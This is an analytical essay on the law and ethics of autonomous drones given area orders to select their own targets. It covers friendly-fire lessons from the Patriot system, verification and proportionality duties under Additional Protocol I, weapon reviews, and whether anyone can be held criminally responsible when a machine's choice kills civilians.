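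The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found other causes. The electronic system meant to identify friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in earlier exercises. Patriot batteries also received too little information from other radars and aircraft. Their largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, but over 30 days the batteries faced nine missiles amid some 41,000 friendly sorties. The board recommended giving operators more control.

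The two mistakes make up 18 percent of the times the batteries fired, but only about one mistake per 20,500 sorties. Such a machine is hard to supervise because an operator who watches thousands of harmless flights will almost never see it make a fatal mistake, and so has little practice in catching one. A very low error rate per object can still make a large share of the attacks wrong, as with the civilian vehicles around a single lorry. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, automation and its speed were probably enough by themselves to cause the Tornado shootdown, though other safeguards might have prevented it.

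SIPRI's review of research on supervising automation supports Hawley's diagnosis. The more reliable people think a system is, the less closely they monitor it, especially when they have other tasks. When something goes wrong, someone who has not been involved may take too long to understand the situation. One Patriot commander described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People also make the opposite mistake and ignore correct information from a system they distrust. SIPRI's example is the American warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Requiring operators to overrule the machine more often would therefore not be a safe remedy.

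These inquiries can't show how often supervisors succeed, because investigators study the aircraft that crews shot down, not those that an alert operator spared. To measure this, researchers would have to put false targets into realistic simulations, give operators different amounts of time, and count how many attacks they stopped. The Patriot is also an imperfect comparison for a small drone. Its crews were defending themselves and others against fast missiles, so hesitation could be fatal, while a drone crew attacking a depot can usually abandon the attack safely. But drone crews may also be tired, and they often look at a much worse picture.

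The problem continued after 2003. In December 2024 an American warship shot down a US Navy Super Hornet over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI*. Both pilots ejected safely.

Better training and displays can help, and SIPRI reports that people supervise better when they take an active part. More people help too. The researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, whom SIPRI cites, proposed one person per vehicle, one per payload and one safety officer. A single drone with one explosive charge would then need three people, and the ten quadcopters that a Ukrainian unit reportedly launched near Bakhmut would have needed 21. An army that adopts autonomous drones because it is short of pilots is unlikely to assign that many people.

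### What logs and wreckage can show

After a strike on the wrong object, the most useful record would be one made on board, containing the camera pictures, every object the software detected, each object's score, the drone's estimated position and any commands it received. Suppose the drone at the depot has hit an ambulance. If the log shows that the software labelled the ambulance a lorry, recognition failed. If the software locked onto a lorry and the tracking box then jumped to the ambulance, tracking failed. If the drone's estimated position was 400 metres off, the error began with navigation. If the drone instead hit a baker's lorry that the software had correctly labelled a lorry, the log would show no malfunction, and investigators would have to ask why the crew chose that class of target in that place.

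Damage assessment can show what the weapon hit, but not which of these errors occurred. A reconnaissance drone may later film a burnt ambulance, and people on the ground can identify the dead, but any of the errors would leave the same wreck.

An expendable drone may leave no usable log. Its explosive can destroy the memory, its makers may have encrypted the data or never programmed the drone to record any, and a drone without a transmitter can't send a copy elsewhere. Investigators can learn how people prepared the drones from the data on the modules recovered after the Zaporizhzhia strike, but those data are not flight recordings.

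One partial remedy would be a transmitter that switches on only during the dive and sends the last pictures to the crew. The drone would need no receiver, and the crew would not have to transmit, which could reveal their position. Nobody could use this link to stop the attack, but the army would learn what its weapon had hit. The transmission would give the defenders a few seconds' warning, and their jamming might block the pictures.

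The records on the launching side are easier to keep because they never leave the ground. They include the area order, the photographs the planners used and their age, the target profile, the threshold, the software version and the results of earlier tests. With an exact copy of the software, engineers could test whether it tends to mistake ambulances for lorries. But without the images the software processed during the attack, they couldn't be sure of reproducing the fatal decision. Joseph Chapa, a former officer and scholar of military ethics, told the same congressional hearing that small changes in input can substantially change a statistical AI system's output.

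But the army that made the attack holds these records, and it may not keep them properly or want to share them. Even the Defense Science Board, which had access to American officers and data, wrote that there was often too little data to determine the exact causes of the friendly-fire incidents. Hehir (2026) writes in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* that when journalists and others asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the US Department of War said it could not determine whether AI had been used. Military Times reports that a Pentagon inspector general's review released in May found that funding had ended for a platform meant to manage data on civilian harm.

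### Whether control before launch is enough

People who debate these weapons often ask for "meaningful human control", but they mean different things by it. *Filling the Empty Box*, from the European Society of International Law, describes it as a requirement that would limit a weapon's autonomy in selecting and engaging targets. An area order gives that task to the weapon, so it can hardly satisfy a strict version of the requirement. SIPRI's version requires users to be reasonably certain what effects the weapon will have where they use it, and to exercise their own judgement and intent in the particular attack. A crew might do both without choosing the individual target.

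The disagreement is largely about when people should exercise control. According to Varella's (2025) *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS*, Germany said at a May 2025 consultation on the treaty text that people will mostly exercise control before the weapon selects and engages a target. Australia said that control at that moment is not always necessary. France agreed that earlier control was essential, but added that some situations require more direct control during use, such as the ability to switch the weapon off where feasible. Human Rights Watch replied that the value of a kill switch depends on how much time an operator has to use it, and that preset limits become less useful the further ahead people set them. It wanted people to exercise control at the time of the attack rather than long before it.

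People who think control before launch is enough can point to artillery. A gun crew can't recall a shell it has fired, yet few people would say artillery is outside human control, because the crew chose where and when to fire and knew roughly what the shell would do. If that is enough for a gun, a crew that carefully sets a drone's area, time window and target class might seem to have enough control too.

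A shell does not choose among objects. If an ambulance drives into a field two streets away from the aim point, the shell won't turn towards it, but a drone ordered to find a target in that area might.

But a defender of the drone can argue that a shell explodes even if an ambulance has reached the aim point, while a drone may recognise the ambulance and not strike it. It also doesn't always matter that a machine chooses the target. If a fenced depot contains only empty army lorries, and the crew has good reason to believe that nobody else can get in, the crew would have been willing to hit any lorry the drone picks. The crew can therefore take responsibility for every possible result, even though it doesn't know which will occur.

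This answer works for the depot, and it shows that human control doesn't always require a link. But the crew must know what might be in the search area at any moment during the search. Suppose a shell flies for 40 seconds and lands within 100 metres of its aim point, while a drone may search a square two kilometres on each side for 20 minutes. The drone's area is about 130 times as large, and the crew has to know what might be there throughout those 20 minutes. Most people in the square are in much less danger than people near the shell's aim point, because the drone attacks only what it classifies as a target. But the crew can't tell in advance who will be harmed, so it has to consider everyone in the square.

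As the search area and time window grow, the weapon becomes less like artillery and more like a landmine. A soldier who lays a mine also exercises all his control beforehand, by deciding where to put it and whether to fence it off. SIPRI notes that fences and warning signs proved ineffective at protecting civilians from mines, and a 1997 treaty prohibited mines designed to kill people. The comparison isn't exact, because a drone runs out of fuel within hours, while a mine can kill years later. But a crew that lets a drone search for targets along a public road for an hour, relying on yesterday's photographs, has given up much of what makes a gunner's control before firing adequate. The crew could regain some control by choosing a smaller area, waiting for a current picture, or using a drone it can call back.

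## The duty to verify a target that has not yet been chosen

A crew that sends a drone to destroy a fuel tanker must do everything feasible to verify that the tanker is a lawful target. Under an area order, the crew doesn't know which tanker that will be. Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I puts the duty on "those who plan or decide upon an attack" and requires them to verify "the objectives to be attacked". While they plan and decide, they know only the area and the type of target. Once the drone has picked a tanker, they may be unable to see it.

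When states negotiated the treaty in the 1970s, Switzerland and Austria thought that only senior commanders could realistically carry out these duties. Sari reports that most states now disagree. Britain's military manual applies the duty to everyone from commanders-in-chief to individual soldiers who open fire on their own initiative, provided they have some discretion in how they carry out the attack. A drone crew that draws its own search area has that discretion, but a soldier who only launches a drone that headquarters has programmed may have almost none.

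### The rules and the states they bind

Five provisions of Additional Protocol I to the 1949 Geneva Conventions are hard to follow under an area order.

| Provision | What it requires | Difficulty under an area order |
|---|---|---|
| Article 57(2)(a)(i) | Do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective | At launch, nobody knows which object the target is |
| Article 57(2)(b) | Cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that civilian harm would be excessive | Without a link, nobody can see the mistake or stop the drone |
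| Article 51(5)(a) | Do not bombard clearly separate military objectives in a town as if they were one | One search area may enclose several objectives and the streets between them |
| Article 52(2) | Attack only objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage at the time | Either condition may lapse between launch and strike |
| Article 52(3) | In case of doubt, presume that a normally civilian object is not in military use | Recognition software measures what an object looks like, not who uses it |

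Under Article 52(2), an object can be a military objective by its nature, location, purpose or use. A battle tank is a military objective by nature, while a hotel becomes one by use when troops move in and is civilian again when they leave.

By June 2025, 175 states had ratified the treaty, according to the encyclopedia entry *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it but did not ratify it, and Israel, India and Turkey never signed. Russia and Ukraine are both parties. States outside the treaty must still follow customary law, and the ICRC's study of that law includes counterparts to the treaty's provisions on verification, cancellation, separate objectives and the definition of a military objective. The rule on doubt is less clear. The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) attributes the presumption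 of civilian status to the treaty. Where the treaty does not apply, the paper says attackers must assess whether they have enough indications to justify an attack.

### Sari's four parts of verification

Sari divides verification into four tasks. Before hitting a tanker, for example, the attacker has to gather information about it, judge how reliable that information is, decide whether the tanker is legally a military objective, and confirm that the weapon is about to hit the tanker he checked. Sari calls the last task individuation.

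His main claim is that the duty applies to individual objects, not to classes. He relies partly on the wording, since people can attack "objectives" but can't attack a category. He also cites the ICRC's draft rules of 1958, which required attackers to make sure that a target belonged to a category of recognised military importance and that they had duly identified it. Appeals judges took a similar approach in the case of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general who commanded the siege of Sarajevo. The defence tried to justify attacks by the character of the zones where they took place. The judges rejected this and held that attackers must distinguish civilian from military objects case by case.

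If people have already chosen the target, they can finish all four tasks before launch. Under an area order, they can decide that army fuel tankers are military objectives, build the target profile and set the threshold, but they have no individual tanker to confirm. Sari concludes that the duty continues after launch, and that the weapon has to do any task people could not finish beforehand.

How much of the verification is left to the weapon depends on its design. The Harpy homes in on a hostile radar's signal, which is also what makes the radar a target, and dives as soon as it has a match. The SPICE-250 has to recognise learned visual features that tend to indicate a military vehicle but don't prove that it is one, and then track the vehicle until impact. If a weapon's software also adjusted its own target profile during use, it would in effect be changing a legal judgement that people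 had made before launch.

Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. An early draft of the rule said that they "shall ensure" this, and Britain objected that such an absolute obligation was unrealistic. The negotiators settled on "everything feasible", which states generally understand as what is practically possible given both humanitarian and military considerations. A crew that hits the wrong tanker after doing everything feasible has therefore not broken this rule. The dispute about area orders is over what "everything feasible" includes when nobody can look at the individual tanker.

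### Finishing the check before launch

In the ICRC's view, software may do technical tasks, but people must determine whether an attack is lawful. Since nobody intervenes after the weapon is activated, they must do this beforehand for every strike that could occur, anywhere in the area and at any time while the weapon is active, allowing for foreseeable changes. This is much stricter than checking that fuel tankers are a lawful class of target. Marco Sassòli, an IHL scholar whom Sari quotes, is less strict. He accepts that planners can be far from the attack in time and place if they set the limits within which the weapon may strike and supply the information it needs to stay within them.

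Sari objects that people can't classify an object before a person or machine has selected it. In his Lieber Institute article, he adds that the ICRC's position conflicts with its own view of precautions. The ICRC says that attackers must keep their information current up to the launch and, where feasible, during the attack. It also says that an attack by an autonomous weapon begins at activation. Someone or something must therefore keep checking while the weapon searches, and Sari argues that only the machine can do this when the weapon selects its own targets.

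This is a strong objection when the area is open, but weaker at a fenced depot that only army vehicles can enter, because there the crew has already verified every object the drone could pick. (A crew that knows the vehicles this well may also have determined a "specific group of targets", in which case the Chair's reading of the CCW text would not count the weapon as autonomous for that attack.)

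### Requiring a person to look at the object

Others think a person has to judge the individual object at the time of the attack. Richard Moyes, a disarmament campaigner quoted by Sari, argues that "those who plan or decide" means humans, so a machine may not identify and attack an objective unless a human applies legal judgement to that specific objective at that time. The lawyers Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti go further, arguing that the law requires attackers to exercise discretion, that automated systems can't do this, and that autonomous weapons are therefore unlawful.

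An advantage of this view is that somebody can notice what the target profile leaves out, such as a Red Cross flag or a queue of families with jerrycans. But the treaty doesn't say how the people who owe the duty must carry it out. William Boothby, a former British military lawyer, calls the provision "agnostic" about whether a human or some other entity performs the precautions. Most states also don't think the law already bans every weapon that selects its own target. The text they negotiated in Geneva prohibits some of these weapons and sets conditions for the rest, which would make no sense if all of them were illegal. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that distinction limits when and where armies may use autonomous weapons but can't support a blanket ban on existing or near-future ones.

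Even so, the duty to do everything "feasible" to verify a target will often require a person to check it. Sari accepts that if people can verify a target with more confidence than the machine can, they must do so, all else being equal. He makes an exception where a human check would take so long that the military advantage would be lost. That exception may cover a rocket launcher that will drive off in two minutes, but it would hardly cover a tanker parked for the night.

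### Counting the machine's recognition as the check

Sari himself thinks that recognition by the weapon can count as part of a feasible check if it is good enough. He sees nothing in the treaty that reserves any of the four tasks for humans, so for him the test is whether the machine performs them to the standard the law sets for people.

The Australian legal scholar Damian Copeland sees a problem with the rule on doubt, because only people seem able to doubt. Sari replies that the rule prescribes what must happen when information is insufficient, and that software achieves the same result if it doesn't attack below a set score. It is then up to the people who set that score to judge whether it is high enough.

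Countries disagree about how sure an attacker must be that a target is lawful. According to Sari, Norway allows an attack only if the object is more likely than not a lawful target, France and Spain require reasonable certainty, and Britain gives an object the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is substantial. He thinks the required certainty should vary with the military advantage and the risk of misidentification rather than be fixed.

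A maker can't certify recognition as reliable enough in general, even under the modest Norwegian standard of "more likely than not", because the same software with the same threshold can meet that standard in one place and fall short in another. In the illustrative example of one army lorry among civilian vehicles, the drone attacks the first vehicle it flags. About 39 percent of its attacks hit the lorry when 40 civilian vehicles are nearby, and about 89 percent do when there are four.

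A higher threshold doesn't help when the doubt is about who uses the object rather than what it is, as with the identical army and bakery lorries. Sari answers that people make the legal judgement about the class beforehand, but this works only if everything in the class has the same status.

Machine recognition is therefore a plausible check for objects that are military by nature and look military, such as rocket launchers, in places where few civilian objects resemble them. If an object is military only because of its use, a person needs current information about that object, or about every object of that kind in the area. The ICRC's proposal to limit autonomous weapons to objectives that are military by nature draws much the same distinction.

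### A fuel depot beside a petrol station

In this invented example, an army keeps ten tankers in a fenced depot on the edge of a town. A public petrol station stands on the other side of the fence, and a civilian tanker delivers fuel there most mornings. A crew draws a search area around both sites for a drone that recognises fuel tankers.

The ten army tankers are military objectives as long as they supply the army and destroying them would offer a definite advantage. The delivery tanker is a civilian object, even though the software would correctly label it a tanker. The station is civilian too, but it may become a military objective for as long as military convoys regularly fill up there. One officer buying petrol for his car would hardly be enough to make it one.

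With this search area, activating the drone in the morning is probably illegal, even before it hits anything. The ICRC says that activating an autonomous weapon against a type of military vehicle is an indiscriminate attack when the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger it. The crew can avoid this by moving the boundary inside the fence. If it also has good evidence that only army tankers enter the depot, it has verified any tanker the drone might choose. The crew also has to leave a margin for navigation error, since a drone that is 50 metres off may search the station's forecourt.

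An unmarked tanker at the depot gate could be delivering to the army, or its driver could be asking for directions. The software cannot detect that the tanker's status is in doubt, so the crew has to leave the gate out of the search area beforehand.

Suppose the army has a second depot across town, and the crew draws one boundary around both. Article 51(5)(a) prohibits bombardment that treats separate objectives in a town as a single one. This may not cover a drone that hits one tanker and spares the houses in between, because the rule is mainly a safeguard against spreading bombs over a whole district. But the drone would search streets that nobody has checked, and the ICRC notes that a 1996 protocol applies the same prohibition to mines, which also explode only when something triggers them. The crew can avoid the problem by giving two drones separate areas.

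Finally, suppose a scout reports ten minutes after launch that the army has moved its tankers out of the depot and an aid convoy has parked its own there. If the crew has a link to the weapon, it must cancel the attack. If it doesn't, cancelling isn't feasible, so failing to cancel doesn't breach Article 57(2)(b). Any breach would have come earlier, when the crew chose the weapon. The ICRC argues that using an autonomous weapon can't excuse an attacker from a precaution that another available weapon would have allowed. A crew that had a suitable piloted drone available, and no good reason not to use it, would have to explain its choice.

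### Proportionality when the drone may hit any tanker

Both the expected civilian harm and the expected military advantage depend on what the weapon will hit, which the crew doesn't know. Suppose nine of the army's tankers stand at least 150 metres from the petrol pumps, and burning one would probably harm no civilians. The tenth stands against the fence, and a fire there would spread to the station and kill about six people. A commander thinks destroying one tanker isn't worth six lives.

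If the drone is equally likely to pick any of the ten, the expected number of deaths is 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6. The commander might consider that acceptable and approve the attack. The wording of the rule gives this reasoning some support, because it concerns the harm an attack "may be expected to cause", and 0.6 is the expected number.

On the ICRC's view, the attack is unlawful because every possible strike has to be proportionate, and a strike on the tanker by the fence wouldn't be. This seems right. If the crew may not choose that tanker itself, it is hard to see why it may let software choose it at random, since the strike would cause the same six deaths for the same military gain. The crew can also move the boundary to exclude that tanker, which leaves nine of the ten targets. The duty to minimise civilian harm would require this anyway, and so would Article 57(3), which requires an attacker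 who can choose between objectives of similar military value to choose the one that endangers civilians least.

The estimate must also cover objects the drone might hit by mistake. Suppose that, even with the smaller area, there is a 5 percent chance that a navigation error leads the drone to the delivery tanker on the forecourt, where an explosion would kill ten people. That adds 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 expected deaths, nearly as many as the tanker by the fence did. Hitting this tanker would also bring no military advantage. The crew also has to count foreseeable indirect harm, for example if the town's ambulances depend on the station for fuel.

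If the crew sends ten drones, the advantage becomes harder to define. Several states, including Britain, France and Germany, assess the advantage of an attack as a whole. Destroying all the tankers might halt a brigade, which could be worth much more than ten times the value of destroying one. The ICRC accepts this reasoning for strikes that belong together, such as those on the radars of one air-defence system, but only if the whole attack is a finite event with defined limits. A crew therefore couldn't add up the value of any tankers its drones happened to find along a road that day.

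Sari thinks the proportionality rule applies only once the weapon has selected a specific target, so nobody can complete the proportionality assessment at launch. He sees three ways to comply. The weapon can send its picture to a person who decides whether to attack, but this slows the attack and needs a communications link. The software can make the assessment itself, which Sari says is beyond current systems. Or the weapon can break off whenever it detects that civilians or civilian objects are at risk. This is the easiest to build, but it makes the weapon much less useful, since even a garden shed near the target would stop the attack.

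For a drone without a link, assessing every possible strike in advance and breaking off an attack work best together. The crew can study the ten tankers and the fence before launch, but it can't know whether a mechanic will be standing beside a tanker when the drone arrives.

### What a review of the weapon can settle

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States isn't a party to the protocol, but its army has a regulation on the legal review of weapons.

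Reviewers can reject a weapon that cannot be directed at a specific military objective, or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. The ICRC thinks this would probably exclude a weapon whose software keeps learning after activation in ways its user cannot foresee. For other weapons, reviewers can examine the cameras, the target profile and the test results, and find out what the weapon does when it loses its way or finds no match. They can also approve a weapon with conditions. For example, they might limit the tanker drone to fenced military sites, prohibit its use by day near public roads, and require a boundary margin larger than its worst navigation error in tests.

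The ICRC says that a state must carry out a new review if changes to a weapon alter how it selects or attacks targets. This could become a heavy burden for recognition software, which engineers may retrain within days if, for example, an enemy paints stripes on its lorries. The new version might also accept more civilian vehicles as targets, and a review of the earlier version wouldn't show this. If engineers ran a standard set of test pictures after every change, they would at least find the more obvious problems.

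Reviewers can't know who will own the tanker at the gate on the day of an attack or how many customers will be at the pumps. They also can't weigh six lives against the tanker, because its military value depends on that week's fighting. People have to make those judgements for each attack, even when the weapon has passed review.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

The legality of the Zaporizhzhia strike depends first on whether the petrol station, or the tank the drone was probably meant to hit, was a military objective. Petrol stations are normally civilian, so in case of doubt the planners had to presume that this one was too. Software trained to recognise propane tanks could at best confirm the presence of a tank. Only intelligence about the station could show that it served the Ukrainian army and that destroying it would bring a definite advantage. If the planners had no such intelligence,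 the attack was unlawful, and would have been even if a pilot with perfect video had selected the target.

The case was also a poor example of an individual object that nobody could check in advance. Propane tanks are stationary, so the planners could have found them in a recent photograph and decided which one, if any, was a lawful target. A ban on letting machines choose targets would have made little difference to that task.

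If the station was a military objective, the planners still had to consider the customers, the staff and what a propane explosion would do to the surroundings. They also had to consider the risk of a crash on the way, which is foreseeable when a small drone flies between apartment buildings. The drone killed three people because it hit a wall before reaching the station. Three deaths don't by themselves prove that the attack was disproportionate, but if the planners had no good evidence that the drone could fly through a city safely, it is hard to see how they could have reasonably estimated the harm. The flight was apparently a test, but the same rules apply, since sending explosives at a target in an enemy city is an attack.

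The public record lacks several facts that a lawyer would need. It isn't clear whether Ukrainian forces used the station, what the planners knew about it or how old their pictures were. It is also unclear how large the search area was, what score the software needed before it attacked, or whether it would have broken off the attack if it had detected people. A lawyer would also want to know how often the drone had crashed in earlier flights, whether Russia could have used a piloted or fibre-optic drone instead, and whether anyone had reviewed the weapon before the tests began. Investigators might learn the required score and the rules for breaking off an attack from the recovered modules. Russia holds any intelligence on the station and any results from earlier flights.

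## Whether any person is responsible when the machine's choice kills

The idea that a machine can kill without anybody being to blame comes mainly from two philosophers. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that nobody can fully predict what a learning machine will do, so nobody can fairly be blamed for it. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made a similar argument about weapons.

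Suppose again that a crew sends a drone to an army depot under an area order for military lorries, and that the drone hits an ambulance and kills the driver. For this death, the argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A person deserves blame for a death only if he had enough control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
2. The operator didn't choose the ambulance. He launched a drone at an area and a kind of object.
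3. The commander who ordered the flight and the developers who trained the software didn't foresee that the drone would choose the ambulance.
4. The drone did choose it, but a machine can't deserve blame.
5. So nobody is to blame for the driver's death.

Sparrow thinks soldiers owe it even to their enemies that somebody can answer for each death, and that an army that kills without such accountability treats people like vermin. He accepts that accidents happen in every war and that sometimes nobody is to blame for them, but he thinks it is wrong to use a weapon whose nature typically leaves nobody to blame. According to the Future of Life Institute, Human Rights Watch found no plausible way to resolve the legal problem in 2015 and called for a ban.

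### Control over a choice and control over a risk

Matthias argues that whoever runs an ordinary machine according to its manual takes responsibility for the result, because the manual lets them predict it. If the machine doesn't behave as the manual describes, the manufacturer is responsible. Sometimes nobody is responsible, as when a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a radio delay of 20 minutes, and it falls into a hole. Matthias thinks learning machines will produce many more such cases, because nobody can write an accurate manual for a machine that learns.

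But a person can deserve blame for an outcome he didn't choose. A man who shuts his eyes and fires a rifle into a crowd doesn't choose his victim, but we blame him because he controlled the risk and knew it was large. If that kind of control is enough for blame, the crew can deserve blame for the ambulance driver's death even though they didn't choose the ambulance.

Matthias anticipates this in a footnote. Even if 97 percent of lifts run within 1 percent of their best performance, he writes, that is no guarantee against errors, so the figure doesn't help to settle who is responsible. He is right that it doesn't settle whom to blame for one late lift, but a builder can use it to decide whether to install the lift, and a crew can use an error rate to decide whether to launch a drone. Matthias allows that a manufacturer may be to blame for selling such lifts without properly advertising their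 dangers. He adds that there may be no safer alternative, and that society can't do without learning machines. This is plausible for his example of software that diagnoses lung cancer where there is no pathologist, but less plausible for an attack on a lorry, since an army can often use another weapon, wait, or leave the lorry alone.

The operator didn't choose the ambulance, but he did choose the area, or at least launched a drone into it. If the drone had destroyed an army lorry, nobody would say that he had no part in it. A defender of the argument can reply that the operator wanted to hit a lorry, not an ambulance. That matters because it means he didn't intend the death, though he may still have accepted a known risk of it.

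Sparrow accepts much of this for the weapons of his day. He considers them "analogous to other long-range weapons that may go awry," such as artillery, whose users accept the risk that a shell may land off target. His argument is about future machines with something like beliefs and desires. In his main example, an aircraft bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, deliberately rather than through a targeting error, perhaps because guarding them would take too many resources or to avenge destroyed robots.

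A drone that compares camera pictures with a target profile has no such reasons. The weapon in Sparrow's paper that comes closest to carrying out an area order is LOCAAS, a missile the US Air Force was then developing. It was to search 33 square miles for air-defence systems, armoured vehicles and other targets, and choose between three warhead settings. Sparrow doesn't say whether he would class it with artillery. On his account, though, the commander stops being responsible when the machine really decides, and today's drones probably don't. The argument about area orders therefore depends mostly on Matthias's point about prediction.

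### What commanders and developers can foresee

A commander is to blame for a drone hitting an ambulance if they could have foreseen that kind of error, even if nobody at headquarters could have foreseen that the drone would hit that particular ambulance.

Matthias gives two reasons why people may be unable to foresee even the kind of harm a machine might cause. First, some machines keep learning while they work. He imagines a robotic pet that discovers it can save its battery by galloping, then runs into a child and injures them. By then, the robot no longer behaves as it did when the manufacturer tested it. Second, neural networks are opaque even after training, so engineers can discover a network's mistakes only by testing it.

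Learning in flight doesn't seem to be the problem with the drones now in use. No published account of the Zaporizhzhia software describes it. Scaleout's software does change its ranking of targets during flight, but by a formula people have set. As long as the network stays the same between the test and the attack, testers can measure how often it makes a given mistake.

Opacity is a problem because tests can't cover everything. Suppose testers show the software 3,000 pictures of ambulances, in conditions like those of the planned attack, and it never mistakes one for a lorry. They can say with 95 percent confidence that its error rate is below about 0.1 percent (3 ÷ 3,000), but not that it is zero. If an odd shadow then makes the drone mistake an ambulance for a lorry, and the crew had chosen a small area with little civilian traffic, it is hard to find anyone who should have acted differently.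 This is a responsibility gap, but it exists only because people did their work properly. If nobody had tested the software on ambulances, not knowing how it would treat them would itself be a fault.

### Why the machine can't take the blame

Sparrow doubts that anyone could punish a machine. People could switch it off or damage it, but punishment requires suffering, and the suffering must be of a kind we would pity if the machine turned out to be innocent. A machine that could suffer in this way would be a moral person. Armies would then have to mourn its death as they would a soldier's, which would defeat the purpose of sending it in a soldier's place.

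*No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, an article in the same journal, objects that Sparrow's argument rests on an incoherent assumption, that the machine is enough of an agent to make its own decisions but not enough of one to be responsible for them. Sparrow's paper contains a good reply. Child soldiers make decisions that their commanders don't fully control, yet they aren't fully responsible for what they do.

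The comparison with child soldiers supports the assumption, but it also suggests who is to blame. Most people blame the adults who arm children, and recruiting children under 15 is a war crime. Sparrow could answer that the adults are to blame for sending the children but not for each killing. That distinction is worth keeping, because the fault in using a bad weapon also lies in the decision to launch it, but someone is still to blame.

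Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, also thinks that autonomous weapons deserve neither praise nor blame, but he draws the opposite conclusion. He regards the weapon as a tool and thinks our ordinary moral understanding of war is enough to determine who is to blame for a wrongful killing. This describes today's drones better than the comparison with children does. But there may still be nobody at fault, because even a well-maintained tool can fail.

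### What a criminal court would have to prove

A person can deserve blame without being guilty of a crime. The main test for war crimes is in the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC). The court can try crimes committed in Ukraine, including those committed by Russians, although Russia isn't a member.

Under Article 30 of the statute, a crime normally requires intent and knowledge. For a consequence such as a death, the accused must have meant to cause it or known that it would happen "in the ordinary course of events," which the court's judges have read as requiring virtual certainty. The statute also makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians or civilian objects. *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025), a reply to another legal scholar, cites an ICC decision for the view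 that such crimes require direct intent, meaning that the accused must want to hit civilians. *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes* (Jain, 2021) describes the responsibility gap in legal terms: if an algorithm carries out the act, no human has the guilty mind that the crime requires.

The illustrative depot with one military lorry and 40 civilian vehicles shows how demanding this is. A drone that attacks the first vehicle it flags hits a civilian vehicle about 60 percent of the time. A commander who knows this and launches one anyway takes an appalling risk, but he isn't virtually certain that it will hit a civilian vehicle. If he launches five such drones, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one hits a civilian vehicle is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99 percent, so for practical purposes he knows it will happen. It is unclear whether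 judges would treat the five launches as one attack, or accept this knowledge as proof that he directed the attack against civilian objects.

The statute also punishes launching an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm clearly excessive in relation to the military advantage. This crime may fit better, but it too requires knowledge, and a prosecutor would have to prove that the commander had seen the figures.

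Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustifiable risk, should be enough to convict. When the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, over the siege of Sarajevo, it held that wilfully attacking civilians includes doing so recklessly, but not merely negligently. The wording of Article 30 makes this harder to argue at the ICC. Bo expects the test for autonomous weapons to shift towards knowledge and risk, so that a case would depend on what dangers the accused could foresee and understand.

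That would suit area orders, because the people who launch such a weapon usually know about risks but not about individual victims. However, the law of war lets soldiers expose civilians to some risk, so a court would have to decide how much was unjustifiable. Bo asks whether an error rate of 50 or 70 percent would make a weapon inherently indiscriminate and finds no consensus among states on how much error to tolerate.

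### The operator

An operator's blame depends on what he knew and what he could change. A crew that draws its own search area across a busy road has made the central mistake itself. A soldier who only releases a drone that others programmed has done much less, but he may still be to blame if he knows that it targets ambulances or has seen it hit civilians on earlier flights.

An operator who honestly believed that only army lorries were at the depot would lack the intent to attack civilians. Obeying orders wouldn't excuse an operator who knew otherwise. Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, orders excuse a war crime only if the person was legally obliged to obey and didn't know the order was unlawful, and the order wasn't manifestly unlawful.

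There is also a dispute about whether the attack is the operator's act at all. The lawyer Paola Gaeta, whom Bo cites, thinks this is unclear when a system failure causes the prohibited attack. In an example on the ICRC's law and policy blog, an officer activates an automatic system that protects a vehicle, and a malfunction makes it fire into a group of civilians. But according to the blog, the link between the officer and the deaths may be easier to prove than if a human subordinate had fired, since the weapon would not have fired unless somebody had activated it. The same seems true of a drone. A prosecutor could show fairly easily that the launch led to the death, but would find it much harder to prove what the operator knew and wanted.

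### The commander

A commander usually has more control than the operator. He can choose another weapon, ask for test results, demand a newer picture or cancel the mission, so he can't plead ignorance as easily. A 2026 article in The Cove describes a typical difficulty for Australian commanders who must act on targets recommended by AI. The commander neither built nor reviewed the software, can't fully audit it, and has 90 seconds to decide. If his superiors have put him in that position, they bear part of the blame. An area order usually leaves more time, because someone can study the software days before the launch.

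A commander who orders a crime is himself guilty if he meets the same test of intent and knowledge. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, in Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is also responsible for crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew or "should have known" about them and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. Because "should have known" is much easier to prove than intent, Article 28 looks like an obvious way to close the gap. Bo reports that many people think holding the commander responsible solves the whole problem.

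But Article 28 requires a crime by a subordinate. If the crew believed it was attacking army lorries, it probably committed no crime, so the commander had none to prevent or punish. The drone can't count as the subordinate, because it isn't a member of the commander's forces and can't form intent. Alessandra Spadaro makes this point in the title of a 2023 article that Bo cites, *A Weapon Is No Subordinate*.

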